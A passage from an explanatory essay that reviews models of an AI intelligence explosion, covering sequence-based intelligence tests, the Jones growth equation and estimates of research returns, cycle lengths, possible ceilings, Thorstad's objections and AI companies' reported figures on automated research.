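The sequences are in English and draw mostly on Western culture. Their most common themes are cooking, farming, sport, law and folklore. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, proposes a test based on similar theory but tries to remove human content. Hernández-Orallo objects that its mostly binary sequences are not guaranteed to have a single reasonable continuation. He accepts cultural bias as a consequence of counting what people know, and says that other languages and reference machines could reduce it.

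It is harder to say whether success at sequences tells us much about other abilities. Simple programs have done well on human intelligence tests. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) mentions one that passed by applying ready-made rules to common kinds of sequence. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) uses such cases to argue that tests designed for people do not work for machines. *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* (Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues) adds that the link between narrow and broad abilities may not hold outside the human population.

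Ten of the twelve models in C-test ONE also appear in Epoch AI's index, and their abilities on the two scales correlate at 0.87, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.97. The sequences therefore seem to reflect something that other benchmarks also measure, at least in current language models, whose developers train them in similar ways.

That could change if developers trained models for this test. The code is public and produces new problems with known answers, which is what a company needs to train a model by trial and error. A model could then gain many bits on sequences without becoming much better at science, where researchers choose their own experiments and nobody has written down the rule in advance.

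## Growth models that replace intelligence with research efficiency

Most researchers who build mathematical models of an intelligence explosion track efficiency, meaning how much research labour AI systems can do on a given amount of hardware. They do not try to measure how intelligent the systems are.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates this labour for one company. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a researcher's working day. The hardware could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, assuming that future models work as well as experts and need no more computing power than today's. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be about ten times too high or too low.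 If engineers halved the computing power the models need, the same hardware would do the work of 40 million researchers, which gives "twice as efficient" a clear meaning that "twice as intelligent" lacks.

### The growth equation

Recent models often start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is efficiency and L is the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

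The left side is the speed at which A rises, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by only 1.74. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

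With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, percentage growth keeps slowing down. But if AI does all the research, more efficient AI means more research labour. Ord writes this as L = CA, where C is the computing power devoted to the research. Substituting CA for L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, we can write the constant part as k and define r = 1 + λ − β, which gives dA/dt = kA^r. When λ is greater than β, r is above 1, and the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the greater difficulty of finding the next one.

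The table shows how A grows from a starting value of 1 if k is 1.

| r | Kind of growth | A at time 0.9 | A at time 1 | A at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.9 | 2 | 11 |
| ½ | Quadratic | 2.1 | 2.25 | 36 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.5 | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 10 | Infinite | – |

When r is below 1, percentage growth slows, but A still eventually passes every finite value. These diminishing returns are milder than those in the halving series 100, 110, 115, 117.5, which never reaches 120. When r is above 1, A always reaches a singularity.

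The singularity depends partly on using a power of A. Ord shows that if each AI researcher's contribution instead rises with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, because they learn a little from one another, then A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

### An explosion of labour

Ord points out that such a model describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. A company could go from 20 million artificial researchers to 20 billion without any of them being more intelligent than the first. The larger group might achieve far more, but it isn't clear how a group's intelligence depends on its size, as Hutter noted about societies of software agents.

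Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the machines could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so when this helped more. This is a reasonable argument for a lower bound on how much research they would get done, but not on how intelligent they would become.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measure gains in ability by their equivalent in efficiency. A new ability "doubles" AI software if it increases the systems' cognitive output as much as doubling their efficiency would. This unit has a practical meaning, but it works only where more researchers can substitute for better ones. Chan and colleagues note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, some gains in ability have no equivalent in efficiency, and these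 may matter most for superintelligence.

### Estimates of r

Unlike Ord, Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. In Jones's equation this is λ/β, the definition Chan and colleagues also use. Both versions of r are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values usually differ. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 1/3, Eth and Davidson's r is 3 and Ord's is 1.67.

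Eth and Davidson imagine that software takes a month to double when AI first takes over all the research. If their r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 81 days. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the yearly progress of the best AI systems in 2025.

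Eth and Davidson estimated r mainly from Epoch AI's studies of how algorithms had improved as the number of researchers grew. The central estimates were 1.4 for computer vision, 0.8 for chess programs, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 1.1 and 3.5 for two kinds of mathematical problem solver. They raised their overall guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements these studies left out. Because hardware had also been growing, and progress might be harder without that growth, they then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, a range that allows for either an explosion or a slowdown.

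Later estimates have not settled whether r is above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and found likely values on both sides of 1. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but only one of the three 90 per cent intervals was entirely above 1.

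Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and efficiency would become infinite about two months later. Chan and colleagues do not expect this, and note that economists have tested such equations mostly on growth of a few per cent a year.

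A λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas Ord gives 1 as the highest value λ should take. Growing computing power may explain the excess. If we reduce λ to 1 but keep the ratio λ/β the same, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. The high λ therefore doesn't affect the conclusion much, but a ratio below 1 would change it completely.

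Another weakness is that the estimates of r are based on the computing power needed to train a model, while the number of artificial researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Eth and Davidson cite evidence from image recognition that the two kinds of efficiency improved at about the same rate, with training efficiency doubling every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of automated AI research.

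Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress can keep accelerating without more hardware or staff, even if AI does not do all the research. This requires better algorithms to improve AI models enough, and those models to speed up research enough. They estimate that multiplying the efficiency of algorithms by 2.7 raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. For progress to keep accelerating, those 6.5 points must increase research effort by about the same factor, or roughly 15 per cent per point.

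Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that its models had made them four times as productive. Even if this is correct, productivity rose by only 9 per cent per point. To meet the 15 per cent condition over those 16 points, the models would have had to make research more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was probably not accelerating by itself over this period, but they expect the gain per point to be increasing.

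### What survives a change of scale

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, so that Ord's r is 2. Then A is 1/(1 − t) at time t. The table compares A with its natural logarithm and with a rescaled version that never exceeds 1.

| Time | A | log A | A/(1 + A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.909 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.990 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
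| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |

The logarithm of A grows much more slowly than A but becomes infinite at the same time, as with chess ratings and the strengths behind them. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too, so a singularity on one measure is a singularity on every similar one. The measure in the last column is not similar to A, because it only rises to 1.

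Faster-than-exponential growth, by contrast, can disappear when we take logarithms, which turn equal percentage gains into equal absolute gains. In one of Ord's examples, a measure grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If this pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, but its logarithm grows only quadratically, as 0.05t².

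Taking logarithms twice turns the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 into linear growth. The base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which grow exponentially, and the base-2 logarithms of those numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which grow linearly. On an ordinal scale, all three sequences are equally good descriptions. But if the original numbers count researchers, the first sequence has a clear meaning, because the number of researchers squares at every step.

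The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure A. If r is 2 for A, it is 1.5 for A². Raising A to any positive power keeps r on the same side of 1, but taking the logarithm of A turns exponential growth, where r is 1, into linear growth, where r is 0.

Cunningham and colleagues note that their condition does not depend on how they number the levels of AI capability. If Epoch AI multiplied every score by ten, an improvement worth 6.5 points would be worth 65, and each point would have to increase research effort by only about 1.5 per cent to meet the condition. The score only links better algorithms to faster research, so it cancels out of the calculation. Researchers could therefore find out whether efficiency will accelerate without agreeing on a scale of intelligence, but they would still need one to say whether intelligence was accelerating too.

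### How long each cycle takes

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but companies improve AI in steps. They build a system, use it to help design a better one, train the new system and start again. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes at least a week, no more than 52 fit into a year. Even if each cycle multiplied efficiency by a trillion, efficiency would still be finite at the end of the year.

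Ord proves that a process made up of such steps has a singularity exactly when it meets both of these conditions:

- The lengths of the cycles add up to a finite time, even though there are infinitely many cycles.
- The gains from the cycles add up to infinity.

For example, suppose that the first cycle takes 12 months and each later cycle takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many cycles then take a total of 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 months. If efficiency starts at 1 and rises by 1 in every cycle, it grows without limit over that time, so there is a singularity after ten years.

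| Cycle | Length of cycle | Total time | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 2 |
| 10 | 4.6 months | 78 months | 11 |
| 20 | 1.6 months | 105 months | 21 |
| 50 | 2 days | 119.4 months | 51 |
| 100 | 15 minutes | 119.997 months | 101 |

Now suppose that the nth cycle takes 12/n months, so that the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. These lengths also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit. A million cycles would take about 14 years. Only finitely many cycles would fit into any given period, so there would be no singularity even if efficiency squared in every cycle.

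The singularity in the table requires machines to design, train and test a better system in 15 minutes by the hundredth cycle, and in less than a second soon afterwards. Chan and colleagues say a single training run can now take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to train systems faster. If the first run took two months and each later run took 10 per cent less time, infinitely many runs would fit into 20 months. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero in practice, because each improvement must take some minimum time.

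Their disagreement matters less for an intelligence explosion than for a singularity. In Eth and Davidson's example, the first 20 runs would take less than 18 months, and the next would take about a week. Machines might improve enormously in those months even if no run could be shorter than a week.

Generation times also affect the speed of growth when there is no singularity. Yudkowsky explains that the first man-made nuclear chain reaction took two minutes to double its output only because some of the neutrons emerged late. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, the same growth per generation would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Similarly, knowing how much better each AI system is than the last doesn't tell us how fast AI will improve unless we also know the time between systems.

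### Where growth might stop

Ord lists several kinds of ceiling that could end an explosion:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
- Resources may limit intelligence. The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows.
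- The best possible neural networks may fall far short of the best possible algorithms.
- The available training data may lack information that some skills require, especially knowledge that people have never put into words.
- The first system may have flaws that stop the process before it reaches any of these limits.

Explosions could therefore end at very different levels of intelligence. An explosion that reached the limit of neural networks might resume if someone found a better kind of algorithm, but one that reached the limit of intelligence itself could not.

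A minimum generation time would limit the speed of growth but not its final level. Ord thinks an explosion might therefore go through several phases. Efficiency would grow exponentially while people do the research, then faster than exponentially as AI takes over and shortens the cycles. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, but at a much higher rate, and finally level off near a ceiling. Measurements from the second phase, the only one faster than exponential, would be a poor guide to what came next.

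### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad uses the world's population to show that rapid growth can closely fit a hyperbola and then stop. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbola to population growth and found that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth has since slowed, and one United Nations projection shows the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Defenders of an intelligence explosion must therefore show that AI will keep improving rapidly over many orders of magnitude, not just that it is improving rapidly now. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, but say that nobody knows when obstacles would begin to slow automated AI research.

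One obstacle is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put far more labour and money into research. Thorstad expects artificial researchers to have the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder regardless of who works on them.

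The growth equation already allows for this through β, so the disagreement is about how large the effect is. Unlike new drugs, which don't create more drug researchers, more efficient AI adds to the labour available for AI research. This could matter a lot. For example, if the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three-million-fold, while research effort rose only 18-fold. If the researchers had been programs whose number grew in proportion to the number of transistors, research labour would have grown far more than the 18-fold increase that was needed.

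Eth and Davidson similarly report that computing power per dollar doubled roughly five to seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, although they think this may be an overestimate. The comparison with AI is imperfect because much of the spending paid for equipment and experiments, which additional artificial researchers would not supply. Still, the result shows that research can become much less productive without preventing an explosion.

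Thorstad's other main objection concerns bottlenecks. If we speed up nine-tenths of a process but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about AI. If a model needs two algorithms that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI improves one until it uses almost none, the model still needs about half as much computing power as before. They therefore expect AI to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows when it depends on something AI cannot yet improve.

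Bottlenecks are a good argument against a singularity, but a weaker one against a dangerous acceleration. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, we would still get a decade of progress every year. A bottleneck that allows a tenfold increase might not reassure people who have to prepare for the results.

The most serious bottleneck may be the hardware for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. Millions of artificial researchers would help little if they had to wait for the same computers. Eth and Davidson reply that experiments need less computing power as algorithms become more efficient, and that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some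 of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

This reply works only if small experiments remain informative. Chan and colleagues say that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. Some advances also help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when it uses little. Nobody has enough data to say how often advances depend on scale in this way.

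Thorstad concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which machines quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, is an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needs. But he says that some weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration, and a prediction that research will become ten times as fast seems closer to those. Estimates of r can support that prediction, but they do not show how intelligent the machines would become.

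### What companies report

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. These figures measure different things, and few measure how fast AI is improving.

| Company | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026 | Who writes the code |
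| Anthropic | AI's share of research and development work done with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026 | How much of the work AI does largely by itself |
| Anthropic | Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Volume of code |
| Google | Staff use AI in almost all coding, technical design and generation of research ideas, to varying degrees | How widely staff use AI |
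| OpenAI | The share of research computing power that goes to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months | How the company divides its hardware |

Chan and colleagues report the shares at Anthropic and the statement from Google, and Cunningham and colleagues report the other two figures. Chan's co-authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, so Chan's paper is not a wholly independent assessment of those companies.

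We cannot tell how much faster work gets done from the share of it that AI does. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI instead did extra work that nobody would otherwise have done, existing projects might not finish any sooner. The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret. If researchers spent a quarter of their time writing code, automating 80 per cent of that work would make them at most 1.25 times as fast.

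The volume of code can also rise much faster than useful research. Cunningham and colleagues consider the upward trend clear but the size of such gains hard to interpret. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 comes closer to measuring a speed-up, but it includes the effects of additional hardware and staff.

To estimate r better, researchers would need to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies and how the companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running artificial researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could also give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power,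 or both. If managers said that twice as many researchers would help little without more computing power, millions of artificial researchers would probably help much less than the simplest growth equation implies.
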